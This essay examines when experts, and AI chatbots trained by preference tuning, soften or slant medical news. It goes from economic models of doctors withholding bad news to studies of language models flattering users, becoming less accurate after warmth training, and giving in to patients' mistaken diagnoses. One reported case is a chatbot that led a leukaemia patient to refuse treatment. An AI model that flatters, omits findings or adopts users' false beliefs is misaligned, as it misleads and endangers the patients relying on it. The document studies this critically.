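Suppose a patient is at 0.45 and his doctor has always followed the correct rule. If she recommends palliative care, he infers that he is in the worse half, and his hope is 0.25. If she recommends aggressive treatment, his hope is 0.75, but his health will be 0.35 instead of 0.45. The extra hope is worth $\tfrac13 \times 0.5 \approx 0.17$ to him, and the lost health is worth $\tfrac23 \times 0.1 \approx 0.07$, so a doctor who wants what is best for him will recommend aggressive treatment.

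Patients who understand their doctor know that she reasons like this, so they read less into her recommendation. With a cutoff at $c$, their expectations are

$$A_1 = \frac{1+c}{2} - \frac{(\tfrac12 - c)^2}{1-c}, \qquad A_0 = \frac{c}{2}$$

The fraction in $A_1$ with the square is the health lost by patients between $c$ and $\tfrac12$, averaged over everyone who hears the hopeful recommendation. Putting these into the cutoff equation with $w=\tfrac13$ gives

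$$\frac12 - \frac{(\tfrac12 - c)^2}{1-c} = 4\left(\tfrac12 - c\right)$$

which has the solution $c \approx 0.38$. About 12% of patients therefore get the wrong recommendation.

### Why reassurance gains nothing on average

The wrong recommendations lower average health from 0.500 to about 0.486. Average hope also falls to 0.486, so patients don't feel better in exchange for their worse health.

The patients whom the doctor moves into the hopeful group have the best outlook of those who should have heard bad news, but a worse outlook than the others in the hopeful group, so moving them lowers the average in both groups. Hope falls from 0.75 to 0.67 after a recommendation of aggressive treatment, and from 0.25 to 0.19 after a recommendation of palliative care. More patients hear the better recommendation, but it is less reassuring, and those who still hear the worse one can be sure that their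 outlook is very bad.

This happens with any rule the doctor follows, as long as patients know the rule and draw the right conclusions. Their expectations are then correct on average, so average hope must equal average health. She can move hope from one patient to another, but the only way to raise the total is to make people healthier. Each patient she comforts feels better than he would have otherwise, but she doesn't take into account that comforting him changes what her words mean to the others.

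The damage grows with the weight patients put on their feelings. If $w$ rises to one half in the same example, 22% of patients get the wrong recommendation, and average hope and health both fall to about 0.453. The patients who would benefit most from trustworthy advice get the least reliable advice. The doctor is more careful when mistakes do more harm. If the wrong treatment is five times as harmful and $w$ is back at one third, the share of wrong recommendations falls to 2.5% and the average loss to 0.003.

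Kőszegi also finds that the distortion disappears when a recommendation reveals nothing about the patient's prospects, as when the right treatment restores everyone to the same health. It follows that some kinds of medical knowledge make honest advice harder to give. A patient who has learned that specialists hospitalise people only when the results are really bad will take hospitalisation as terrible news, so his doctor will hesitate longer to recommend it. An AI system that taught patients what each recommendation usually implies could put the same pressure on their doctors. That seems a poor reason to keep patients ignorant, but it suggests that explaining a recommendation and making it honest are separate problems.

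### When she can show the result

Patients often paste documents into a chatbot, such as a blood test or a pathology report. Suppose the doctor can show the patient such a document or keep it to herself, but won't lie about it. For now, we set aside the choice of treatment and consider only how the patient feels.

If the patient knows that the doctor has the result, she can't hide it from him. If she planned to show only results above 0.5, he would take silence to mean a result between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average. A doctor with a 0.45 would then rather show it, since 0.45 is better than 0.25. Silence would now mean a result below 0.45, or 0.225 on average, so a doctor with a 0.40 would want to show hers too. The same reasoning applies all the way down to the worst result, so the patient learns the result whatever it is.

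Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this "unravelling" argument around 1980 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less to own. A wary buyer would ask what he left off the chart. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the same reasoning for companies deciding what to tell investors. Caplin and Leahy's *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004) extended the problem to experts whose listeners have feelings about the news. Gehle and von Siemens's *Social Preferences, Trust, and Communication when the Truth Hurts* (2024) summarises the result by saying that patients treat no news as bad news, so a caring expert gains nothing by keeping quiet.

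Kőszegi shows how easily this fails when the doctor may not have the result yet and can't prove that she doesn't. Her silence could then mean only that she is still waiting for the result, so she can withhold bad news without revealing that it's bad.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that she has the result and again let every result be equally likely. If $v$ is the patient's hope when she says nothing, she will conceal any result below $v$ and show the rest. His hope after silence is an average over doctors who are concealing something and doctors who don't know:

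$$v = \frac{0.8 \cdot v \cdot \tfrac{v}{2} + 0.2 \cdot \tfrac12}{0.8\,v + 0.2}$$

The solution is $v \approx 0.31$, so the doctor conceals the worst 31% of the results she sees. About a quarter of all patients have a doctor who is hiding a result. Their true average is 0.15, but they believe it is 0.31, so the silence falsely reassures them. Patients whose doctor doesn't know the result should expect 0.50, but they also believe 0.31. The silence makes them too pessimistic only because other doctors hide bad results. The two errors cancel, so average hope is 0.50, the same as if every doctor told the truth.

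Even a small doubt about whether the expert has the result lets her conceal bad news. If there is a 99% chance that she has it, she still conceals the worst 9% of possible results.

In the United States, a portal that posts results immediately largely removes the doctor's excuse of missing information, because the patient can see that the result exists. The excuse remains for a prognosis, which usually isn't in the report, and for a suspicion the doctor hasn't written down. An AI system given the full report has no such excuse. But patients know that these systems overlook and misread findings, so they can't distinguish a system that deliberately leaves out a finding, or says it can't tell what the finding means, from one that really missed it. A caring expert who wanted to conceal something could use that confusion to do so.

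### When very bad news comes out after all

When the patient again has a treatment to choose, the expert conceals different news. If she tells him nothing, he will do whatever suits most people, which could be disastrous for someone with a very serious illness.

Suppose aggressive treatment is wrong only for the worst fifth of patients, those below 0.2, and reduces their health by three times their distance from 0.2. Palliative care reduces the other patients' health at the same rate. Suppose also that patients care equally about feelings and health, and that the doctor has the result 80% of the time. A patient who hears nothing will choose aggressive treatment, which is right for most people, and his hope will be 0.33. The doctor shows results above 0.33 or below 0.13 and conceals those in between.

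For a patient at 0.05, silence would lead to a treatment that leaves his health 0.45 worse off, so she tells him. For a patient at 0.15, the wrong treatment leaves it 0.15 worse off, which is all the health he could still hope for. She stays silent anyway, because he can look forward to 0.33 in the meantime and she gives his feelings and his health equal weight.

So the expert is most likely to withhold moderately bad news, where the harm from a mistake seems tolerable. This might be a finding that needs a follow-up scan in six months, or a treatment that probably won't help much. A test of an AI system's explanations that included only healthy and dying patients could miss most of the problem.

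The expert in this model keeps quiet to protect the patient, but she could also do it to protect his opinion of her. In Gehle and von Siemens's model, the listener can't tell whether a speaker is selfish or compassionate, and later has to decide whether to trust the speaker with money. Under some conditions, both kinds of speaker conceal bad news because the listener would take bluntness as a sign of selfishness. Both kinds reveal it under other conditions and keep the listener's trust. More than one pattern is stable for a wide range of parameter values, so a group can be stuck concealing bad news even when the news would hurt very little. American doctors' reversal on telling patients about cancer between 1961 and 1979 looks a little like a switch between two stable customs, though medicine also changed in many other ways.

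### Patients who take reassurance at face value

All of these calculations rest on the assumption that the patient knows how often his doctor slants her advice and corrects for it exactly. The evidence on chemotherapy makes this hard to believe. If patients discounted reassurance correctly, their expectations would be right on average, but most of the patients with incurable lung or bowel cancer in the study by Weeks and colleagues did not rule out a cure.

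Laboratory evidence also suggests that people are too trusting when information is withheld. In a simple game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could show or withhold what they knew. They showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when they were shown nothing, at least without repeated feedback. The game wasn't about illness, but a patient facing a serious diagnosis gets even less practice, since he seldom has the same conversation twice.

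Kőszegi considers patients who believe that every recommendation is the best one for their health. With such patients, the doctor in the first example, where feelings have a weight of one third, lowers her cutoff very slightly, to 0.375. The results compare as follows.

| | Wrong recommendations | Average hope | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always recommends the right treatment | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
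| She decides case by case and patients see through it | 12% | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| She decides case by case and patients take it at face value | 12.5% | 0.563 | 0.484 |

Now reassurance does work. Patients are less healthy but considerably more hopeful, and their average total utility is 0.510, higher than the 0.500 they would get from a doctor who always told the truth. Kőszegi points out that commitment has no value for such patients. This is probably the theory's strongest argument for a comforting lie, and it depends on the patient never working out what his doctor is doing.

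It also depends on a utility function that counts the patient's hope and later his health, but not how he feels when he learns the truth. Someone who has spent months expecting a cure may be devastated to learn that it was never possible, and angry with the person who let him think so. And the weight of one third is only an assumption. A patient deciding whether to spend his last months in hospital might reasonably not want anyone to trade any of his health for his mood.

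Duraj and He (2019) model someone waiting for news, such as a patient, who feels a gain or loss each time their beliefs change. Further changes in the same direction affect them less and less, so bad news hurts more in instalments than all at once, while good news is more enjoyable spread out. This favours telling someone the worst in one conversation.

But they also consider a well-meaning speaker who talks to a listener over several periods and can't commit in advance to what she will disclose. Unless losses affect him more than equal gains, essentially the only equilibrium is one in which he learns nothing from her. This is probably because she is always tempted to give him a little false hope today, and he ignores her because he expects this. Kőszegi guesses that the pattern is milder when she can prove the results she reports: she withholds bad news at first, then reveals more as the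 decision approaches or as he becomes suspicious. This seems closer to what happens in hospitals, but Kőszegi did not work it out formally.

Repeated conversations with a chatbot are different again, because a patient can ask the same question ten times in an evening. He may notice that the answers vary with his wording and learn to be sceptical. But if he stops at the first answer he likes, repetition won't teach him that.

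### A doctor who misjudges what the patient wants

The doctor in Kőszegi's model also knows exactly how much her patient's feelings matter to him. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011), in *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, cite evidence that real doctors often can't tell how much information patients want, and build a model around this. They borrow psychology's distinction between "monitors", who want detail, and "blunters", who would rather not have it.

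Their example is a man with a severe heart condition. If he changes his diet, stops smoking and takes his medication, he has a 40% chance of living two years and a 60% chance of living ten. The doctor can tell him this or give him only the average, 6.8 years. A blunter prefers the average. In the main version of the model, hearing that he might have only two years upsets him so much that he rejects the advice and keeps smoking. A monitor who gets only the average realises that the doctor has held something back, becomes angry and also ignores her advice.

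The average is accurate, but it is a strange thing to tell a patient because nobody in this example lives 6.8 years. If he is deciding whether to sell his business now, the 40% chance matters far more. The result for blunters also depends on an assumption about how bad it is to ignore the advice. If smoking is bad enough for him, he will follow the advice even though the details upset him, and telling him everything does much less harm.

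Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2017), in *An agency relationship under general conditions of uncertainty*, add the patient's uncertainty about how much his doctor has told him. A monitor may therefore reject good advice because he wrongly believes that she kept something back. So an explanation has to be complete, and the patient has to be able to tell that it is, which is difficult if he already suspects that the speaker is sparing his feelings.

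In the model, a doctor can't ask a patient what he wants to hear, though the routines for breaking bad news require her to. Asking would remove most of her uncertainty about his type, but it wouldn't solve Kőszegi's problem, which arises even when she understands the patient perfectly.

### Why a promise made in advance helps

A doctor would choose differently if she could commit, which means fixing and publishing in advance what she will disclose in each situation, so that no one can soften it case by case. In the first example, she would promise to recommend palliative care to exactly the patients below 0.5, and average health and hope would both return to 0.500.

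The expert would be tempted to break the promise almost at once. The patient at 0.45 gets a total utility of about 0.38 if she keeps it and about 0.46 if she goes back to softening her advice. Every time, she has a reason to make an exception out of kindness to the patient in front of her, but if she always makes one, her patients as a group are worse off. The promise is therefore useful only if something makes her keep it.

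Kőszegi suggests that professional norms can partly prevent experts from withholding bad news, but patients need experts mainly for cases that nobody could describe in advance. A cruder solution is to give the same message whatever the facts are. He thinks the US Department of Homeland Security did something like this after the attacks of September 2001, when it kept its terrorism warnings high even with little evidence of danger. If officials had issued warnings only when they were truly worried, each warning would have caused so much fear that they would have issued far too few. This is a poor model for medicine. If every scan report came with an urgent warning, the warning wouldn't frighten patients much, but they would learn nothing from it.

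The law can also prevent an expert from hiding results. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) treats patients' right to see their laboratory results as a form of commitment. The doctor decides which tests to order and must then reveal what they show, but she can still avoid giving bad news by not ordering a test.

The best policy an expert can commit to is not always complete honesty, however. Honesty is best in Kőszegi's model because hope there rises in exact proportion to expected health. (He reports that when hope doesn't rise this way, the expert still gives the hopeful recommendation too often.) Lipnowski and Mathevet allow for other feelings, such as those of a patient who enjoys good news but would rather not hear about an illness so bad that nothing useful can be done. Telling him only good news fails because he would infer bad news from silence.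 The best policy is to tell him that he needs no treatment only when he is healthy, and sometimes to recommend drastic measures, such as never smoking again, even when he is healthy. A patient who hears the drastic advice can then still hope. This policy protects sick patients by giving false alarms to some healthy ones. Patients know that this can happen, so nobody is deceived on average, but the policy would be difficult to defend to a healthy person who had just undergone unnecessary treatment.

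The published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), shows that for people who dislike information in itself but need it to make decisions, it is enough to recommend an action and leave out the rest. This agrees with the case for volunteering only what is relevant to a present decision.

Chen (2024), in *Information Greenhouse*, examines patients who avoid tests because they dread the result. If fear of the untreated disease would get a patient tested, the doctor does best to warn him about it beforehand. If he would rather not know, she can make a binding promise to deliver a bad result with comforting information about his prospects. More patients then take the test, but the comforting information makes some of them too optimistic about going untreated, and they refuse a treatment they need.

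None of these papers is about AI systems, but it seems reasonable to infer from them that a developer could commit a deployed model to a policy more easily than a doctor can commit herself. A doctor's policy is mostly in her head, and nobody can show her the same patient a thousand times to see what she says. A developer can publish a rule, for example that the system always mentions a recommended biopsy, and outsiders can run thousands of invented reports through the same version of the model and count how often it follows the rule. They could also add "I'm really scared" to half of the reports and see whether the model then mentions the biopsy less often.

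That is easier, but it isn't automatic. Training can make a model depart from its developer's written rule in ways nobody intended, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. The rule would also have to cover which explanation the patient sees. If a system generated five explanations of a report and showed only the most soothing, each of the five could pass an audit even though the one shown was chosen to please the patient.

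## How training teaches a model to reassure

A doctor who softens bad news usually does it out of concern for the patient. A language model can learn the same habit from preference tuning, whether or not it has anything like concern. This training rewards the answers people like at the moment they read them, and most people would rather read that things will probably be fine.

### Raters judge an answer before anyone knows the outcome

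Suppose a 63-year-old man pastes a blood test into a chatbot. His haemoglobin is low enough to make him anaemic, and his ferritin (a measure of stored iron) is very low. He adds that he has been eating much less meat this year, so that must be why. A model might give either of these answers:

> A. Your iron is low, which is very common and easy to treat. Eating less meat could certainly explain it. Iron tablets usually bring the level back up within a few months, and you should start to feel less tired before then. Well done for keeping an eye on it!

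> B. Low iron has made you anaemic. Diet may be part of the reason, but in men of your age doctors usually check for slow bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The cause is often something like an ulcer, but sometimes it is bowel cancer. Please call your doctor this week to ask about tests, even if iron tablets make you feel better.

Answer A contains no obvious falsehood, but it leaves out the one thing the man needs to do. Suppose 100 people without medical training rate both answers right after reading them. In this invented example, A averages 4.5 out of 5, B averages 3.8, and 70 people prefer A. The standard formula for turning such preferences into reward scores puts A about 0.85 points ahead.

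Tuning can turn this modest lead into something close to a rule. In theory, the model that best balances a high score against the penalty for differing from the original model gives the two answers with these odds:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here $P_0$ is how likely each answer was before tuning, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model gives A 70% of the time, which is how often raters preferred it. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it gives A about 97% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula explains how patients could almost always get an answer that three in ten raters disliked.

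Suppose the man takes iron tablets, feels better, and learns eight months later that he has bowel cancer. Answer A keeps its rating of 4.5 because the raters have moved on to other questions, and the question they rated may not have come from a real patient. A physician would probably have preferred B, so it matters a great deal who does the rating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced this effect in an experiment with shopping advice. They trained small Llama models (open models from Meta) as shop assistants. A larger Llama model played the customer, chose a product and rated the service. Only the assistant could see every product's features. A product that met the customer's requirement was worth up to 1 point to them, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. One that didn't was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0.

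When simulated customers gave ratings straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. When the customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, so the timing of the rating seems to have caused the problem. Models trained with immediate ratings on shopping alone also did worse than the original models on general tests of truthfulness, so the problem spread beyond shopping.

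This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the raters in training were simulated, and the subject was shopping, where buyers quickly find out whether a television has the right resolution, rather than medicine. Suppose eight in every 100 men like the one above have cancer, and raters wait for the test results before choosing. If they all preferred answer B in those eight cases but still preferred A 70% of the time in the other 92, A would win about 64% of comparisons overall. A missed cancer would count no more against an answer than a slightly clumsy sentence, because each would lose it one comparison.

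Direct evidence on how people rate medical answers of this kind is scarce. The closest evidence is the chemotherapy study by Weeks and colleagues, in which patients who gave their doctors perfect communication scores were more likely to be wrong about the chance of a cure.

### Training for a warm manner

Developers also train models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the instructions, which call for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" along with empathy and an informal tone.

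The researchers then trained five models from 2024 to imitate the rewritten answers: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. They reworded the medical questions as if a patient's relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old…").

The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, and by 7.43 points on average after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also wrote something sad, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

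The abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. Tables in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint help explain where this comes from. They give the following increases in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user who suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
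| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small got worse by more than 10 points. The largest increase, 27.5 points for Qwen-32B, occurred when a sad user also made a wrong suggestion. GPT-4o, probably the most capable of the five, got worse by roughly 2 to 8 points whatever the user wrote. The headline range therefore seems to describe the worse combinations of model and message, and the average of 7.43 is a better guide to the overall effect of warmth training. The effect of sadness also varied by model. Compared with plain questions, it widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

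Refusals may explain part of the medical result, because the researchers left them out of the error rates. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version refused only 50, so the warm version answered some questions that the original had refused. Refusals can't explain most of the effect, because the other models either refused few medical questions originally or, like Llama-8B, showed large increases in errors mainly when users were sad.

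To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Warm and cold answers may differ in other ways too, but this result makes it unlikely that retraining itself caused the damage. The warm models had also kept most of their knowledge but failed to use it in conversation. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one test.

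A developer can also ask for warmth in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. This had weaker and less consistent effects. Qwen-32B lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost about 4 when a sad user suggested a wrong answer. A hospital that adds "be kind and supportive" to its system prompt may therefore do little harm, but it would have to test this on its own model.

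No one rated any answers in this experiment, so it doesn't show that preference tuning causes the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when developers first trained these models. They also suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. If the second explanation is right, better raters would solve only part of the problem.

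### When the patient already has a mistaken belief

Wrong suggestions raised the error rates of the original models too. Patients often arrive with such suggestions. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to patients' beliefs about cancer treatment, using 1,272 conversations with 14 models between March and September 2025. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models. Newer versions have since replaced several of the 14.

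Each conversation used the same five messages about one treatment. The user asks what the model knows about the treatment being effective, mentions a friend who improved on it, and asks for confirmation that it is safe. The user then thanks the model for recommending it and asks for promotional text for a blog. In the negative version, the user asks about the treatment being ineffective, mentions a friend who got worse, and so on. Half of the treatments were standard, such as chemotherapy, and half were unproven, such as laetrile (a compound sold as "vitamin B17") and colloidal silver.

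GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the conversations on a 12-point safety scale. It counted a conversation as unsafe if it scored 5 or less, or if the model made a critical error such as endorsing something harmful. The share of unsafe conversations was 14.4% when the user's framing contradicted the evidence, by praising an unproven treatment or doubting a standard one, and 5.1% when the framing agreed with the evidence.

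These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary explanations than they seem. In 105 of the 125 unsafe conversations, the model had written promotional text on request. A chatbot shouldn't write advertisements for colloidal silver, but a patient trying to understand a scan report is unlikely to ask for one. Only 20 conversations, under 2% of the total, were unsafe without containing promotional text.

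The automated judge was also imprecise. On 88 pilot conversations, its overall verdict matched the human verdict 72.7% of the time. On individual parts of the scale, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The judge scored too leniently, so the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher. But humans judged only two of the 88 conversations unsafe, so the pilot provides very little evidence of how well the judge recognised unsafe conversations, the most important outcome.

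Three of the 14 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an unsafe response in under 1% of conversations, while two small open models did so in more than a third. The average across all 14 is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for any particular patient.

Patients can also build a mistake into a question without stating it as a belief. A man whose lung cancer has spread might ask, "How soon after the chemo cures me can I go back to work?" A model could give him sensible advice about returning to work and never mention that chemotherapy won't cure him. Kouzy and colleagues cite *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2025), which tested models on questions containing false assumptions about cancer. No frontier model in the study corrected the assumption more than 43% of the time.

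*When helpfulness backfires* (2025), by Shan Chen and colleagues, found that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they knew enough to recognise the error. Similarly, models in the warmth experiments gave worse answers without losing much of their general knowledge. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier.

### Whether newer models give in when a patient insists

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) included much newer models. Two of the nine were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI offer for free. The other seven were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

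The researchers rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases so that the patient describes the symptoms. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without adding any medical information. This diagnosis could be the correct one, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome".

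Models adopted the patient's wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, averaged over close alternatives, unrelated diseases and invented illnesses. The newer commercial models did better. When the belief was a close alternative, models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude never accepted an invented illness and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8% of conversations, whereas Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, did so in half.

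Counting only the cases where a model adopted the patient's belief makes the newer models look steadier than they were. When the patient favored a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna often switched to a diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had put first. On medical exam questions, both models lost about 12 points of accuracy after three rounds of such pressure. Some of this may be general instability, because GPT-5.6 Luna also dropped 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses when the patient asked a neutral follow-up question. But across all nine models, mild disagreement that named no other illness changed the leading diagnosis 65% of the time.

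So the problem is smaller in the newer models but remains. The rates in everyday use could be quite different, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and the cases contained more clinical detail than most patients would type.

It is also unclear whether a longer conversation helps. In the cancer study, 5.2% of conversations were unsafe when the model received all five messages in one conversation, compared with 14.7% when it received each message separately. However, messages such as "Thank you for your advice" make little sense when sent separately, because the model hasn't given any advice yet.

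*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 1.2 million trials with five open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. When the user's question included a false claim, models endorsed it 2.53% of the time. When the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given, the model switched to the false claim 6.99% of the time. These rates measure slightly different things, because the second excludes questions the model initially got wrong. A plausible reading of both studies is that early, correct information helps a model stay consistent, while a direct challenge to that information makes it more likely to back down.

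In half of the trials, the researchers put the verified answer in the system prompt. Models gave in to 6.3% of challenges in those trials, compared with 7.8% in the others. This suggests that when patients paste in their records, having the correct text in the conversation offers only modest protection once they start to argue. Models gave in less often to users who presented themselves as laypeople (5.1%) than to those who claimed to be physicians (9.0%).

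Fake evidence made models more likely to endorse a false claim that came with the question, but less likely to abandon a correct answer they had already given. The written reasoning of two models suggests that they examined the user's evidence more closely when they had already answered, although such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Hopeful and fearful beliefs

A model that agrees too readily could confirm a patient's fears as well as their hopes. The closest evidence comes from the cancer study, where models gave unsafe responses in 15.4% of conversations in which users praised an unproven treatment and 13.4% of those in which users doubted a standard one. If the praise counts as hope and the doubt as fear, models responded unsafely to both about equally often.

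The evidence for fear is weaker than these two numbers suggest, because 8.7% of conversations were unsafe even when the user supported the standard treatment, and the rise from there to 13.4% could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer for unproven treatments, where the rate rose from 1.6% when the user doubted them to 15.4% when the user praised them. The labels are also imperfect, since a woman who says that chemotherapy is useless may be afraid of it or may hope to do without it.

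Manoranjan and colleagues varied the patient's personality as well as the belief. One simulated patient was anxious and quoted things read online, while another resisted the model's diagnosis because of what it would mean and argued for something easier to accept. On average, models adopted the beliefs of these two patients, and of a third who quoted other chatbots, between 12.6% and 21.9% of the time. The researchers chose the beliefs by how far they were from the correct diagnosis rather than by how frightening they were, so the experiment doesn't test fear against hope. The patient who wanted an easier diagnosis, for example, could end up insisting on a worse one.

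The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. Models accepted this belief 43% of the time on average, though Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 9.3% of the time. The patient offered no new symptoms or test results, only a story about being ignored. Some openness to such claims is still reasonable, because people with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis.

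The researchers connect this with the case of Joe Riley, which The New York Times reported in 2026. He is probably the Seattle man with leukaemia mentioned earlier. The AI system had convinced him that he had the rare complication and that his oncologist's recommended treatment would make his condition worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the system cited. They contradicted the system, but Riley kept refusing treatment until it was too late. By agreeing with his frightening belief, the system did the kind of harm people usually expect from false reassurance, because he went without treatment he needed. Training a model to contradict only hopeful patients would not have helped him.

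Kouzy and colleagues also cite Yun and colleagues (2026), who found that a model could reach contradictory conclusions from the same evidence depending on whether a clinical question was worded positively or negatively. A hopeful husband and a frightened wife could therefore ask about the same treatment and come away believing opposite things.

### Whether these studies measure reassurance about a patient's own results

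These experiments are relevant, but none gave a model a patient's own test report and measured whether the explanation was rosier than the report. The warmth study came closest in its wording, with exam questions about a brother or a wife. But its users were sad about life in general, not about the illness in the question, and a wrong answer to an exam question can easily be more alarming than the right one. The 8.6-point rise in medical errors therefore does not measure how much misleading reassurance increased.

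Ping and colleagues took their questions from a collection of general health information. The rate of giving in was lowest, at 1.8%, for general descriptions of a disease and questions about its outlook. This is mildly encouraging, but "What is the outlook for people with this disease?" is much easier to answer honestly than "Am I going to die?"

The scoring also makes softened explanations hard to detect. In the warmth study, the judge had to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer. A model could spend four sentences on harmless explanations, mention cancer in a subordinate clause, and still be marked correct. Manoranjan and colleagues recorded which diagnosis came first in a list, which doesn't show how the model would describe that diagnosis to a frightened person. These methods catch false statements and open agreement with a mistaken belief, but they mostly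 miss omissions and soft wording.

Answer A to the man with low iron, for example, would have been right if he had asked what his blood test showed, since it correctly says that his iron is low. A more direct test would give a model his results with a hopeful message, a fearful message and no message, then ask readers of each explanation how likely they thought cancer was. Until someone does this with current models, we can only guess at the size of the effect on explanations of patients' own results, though there are fairly strong reasons to expect one.

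## Commercial interests and legal duties of those who supply the explanations

Training moves a model toward answers its raters prefer, but the company that trains it chooses the raters, decides which measures to watch and judges when the model is accurate enough to release. Money and the risk of lawsuits affect those decisions. They also affect the hospitals, insurers and drug makers that supply explanations, and these suppliers don't all profit from the same error.

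### What chatbot companies gain from an answer

A company that sells subscriptions benefits from answers that make people want to keep paying, which usually favours reassurance. A company can also benefit from alarm if it judges its product by the number of messages, because frightened people ask more questions. It would count someone who asks about the same blood test ten times in an evening as a highly engaged user. The alarm would have to be fairly mild, though, since a patient who is frightened enough goes to a hospital instead of asking more questions.

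The clearest case of user approval changing a chatbot's answers is probably an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It made the model so agreeable and flattering that OpenAI withdrew it (Reuters, *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition*, 2026). In explaining the failure, OpenAI mentioned a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company reversed the update within days, so it evidently didn't think flattery was good for business in the long run. Nobody seems to have measured how the update affected explanations of test results.

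Advertising creates a more direct interest in alarming users. A person who thinks a result might be serious is more likely to buy a scan, a supplement or a clinic visit than one who has stopped worrying. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". It relaxed this rule in April, and the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026) says that medical advice is "no longer categorically blocked" from ads by default. The 20 November version of the policies still keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend.

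A woman who pastes in her husband's biopsy report should therefore see no ads, but someone who asks "What does a low anion gap mean?" without saying whose result it is might see one. OpenAI also decides case by case which US health companies may advertise. Its list of possible categories includes hospitals, health insurance, dietary supplements, medical testing and disease awareness campaigns, but not prescription drugs. Advertisers are already interested. In July, *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026) listed the categories that might qualify for clients of the health data company IQVIA.

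ChatGPT shows ads only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers cannot alter its answers, and the company does not optimise for time spent. If this is accurate, a clinic cannot pay to make an explanation more alarming. Ads could still influence explanations gradually, because OpenAI both sells the ads and chooses which version of the model to release, and it could come to prefer versions whose users see more ads. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people can trust an inaccurate answer. No independent study appears to have compared explanations of the same medical report on accounts with and without ads, so there is no evidence on whether ads affect the explanations.

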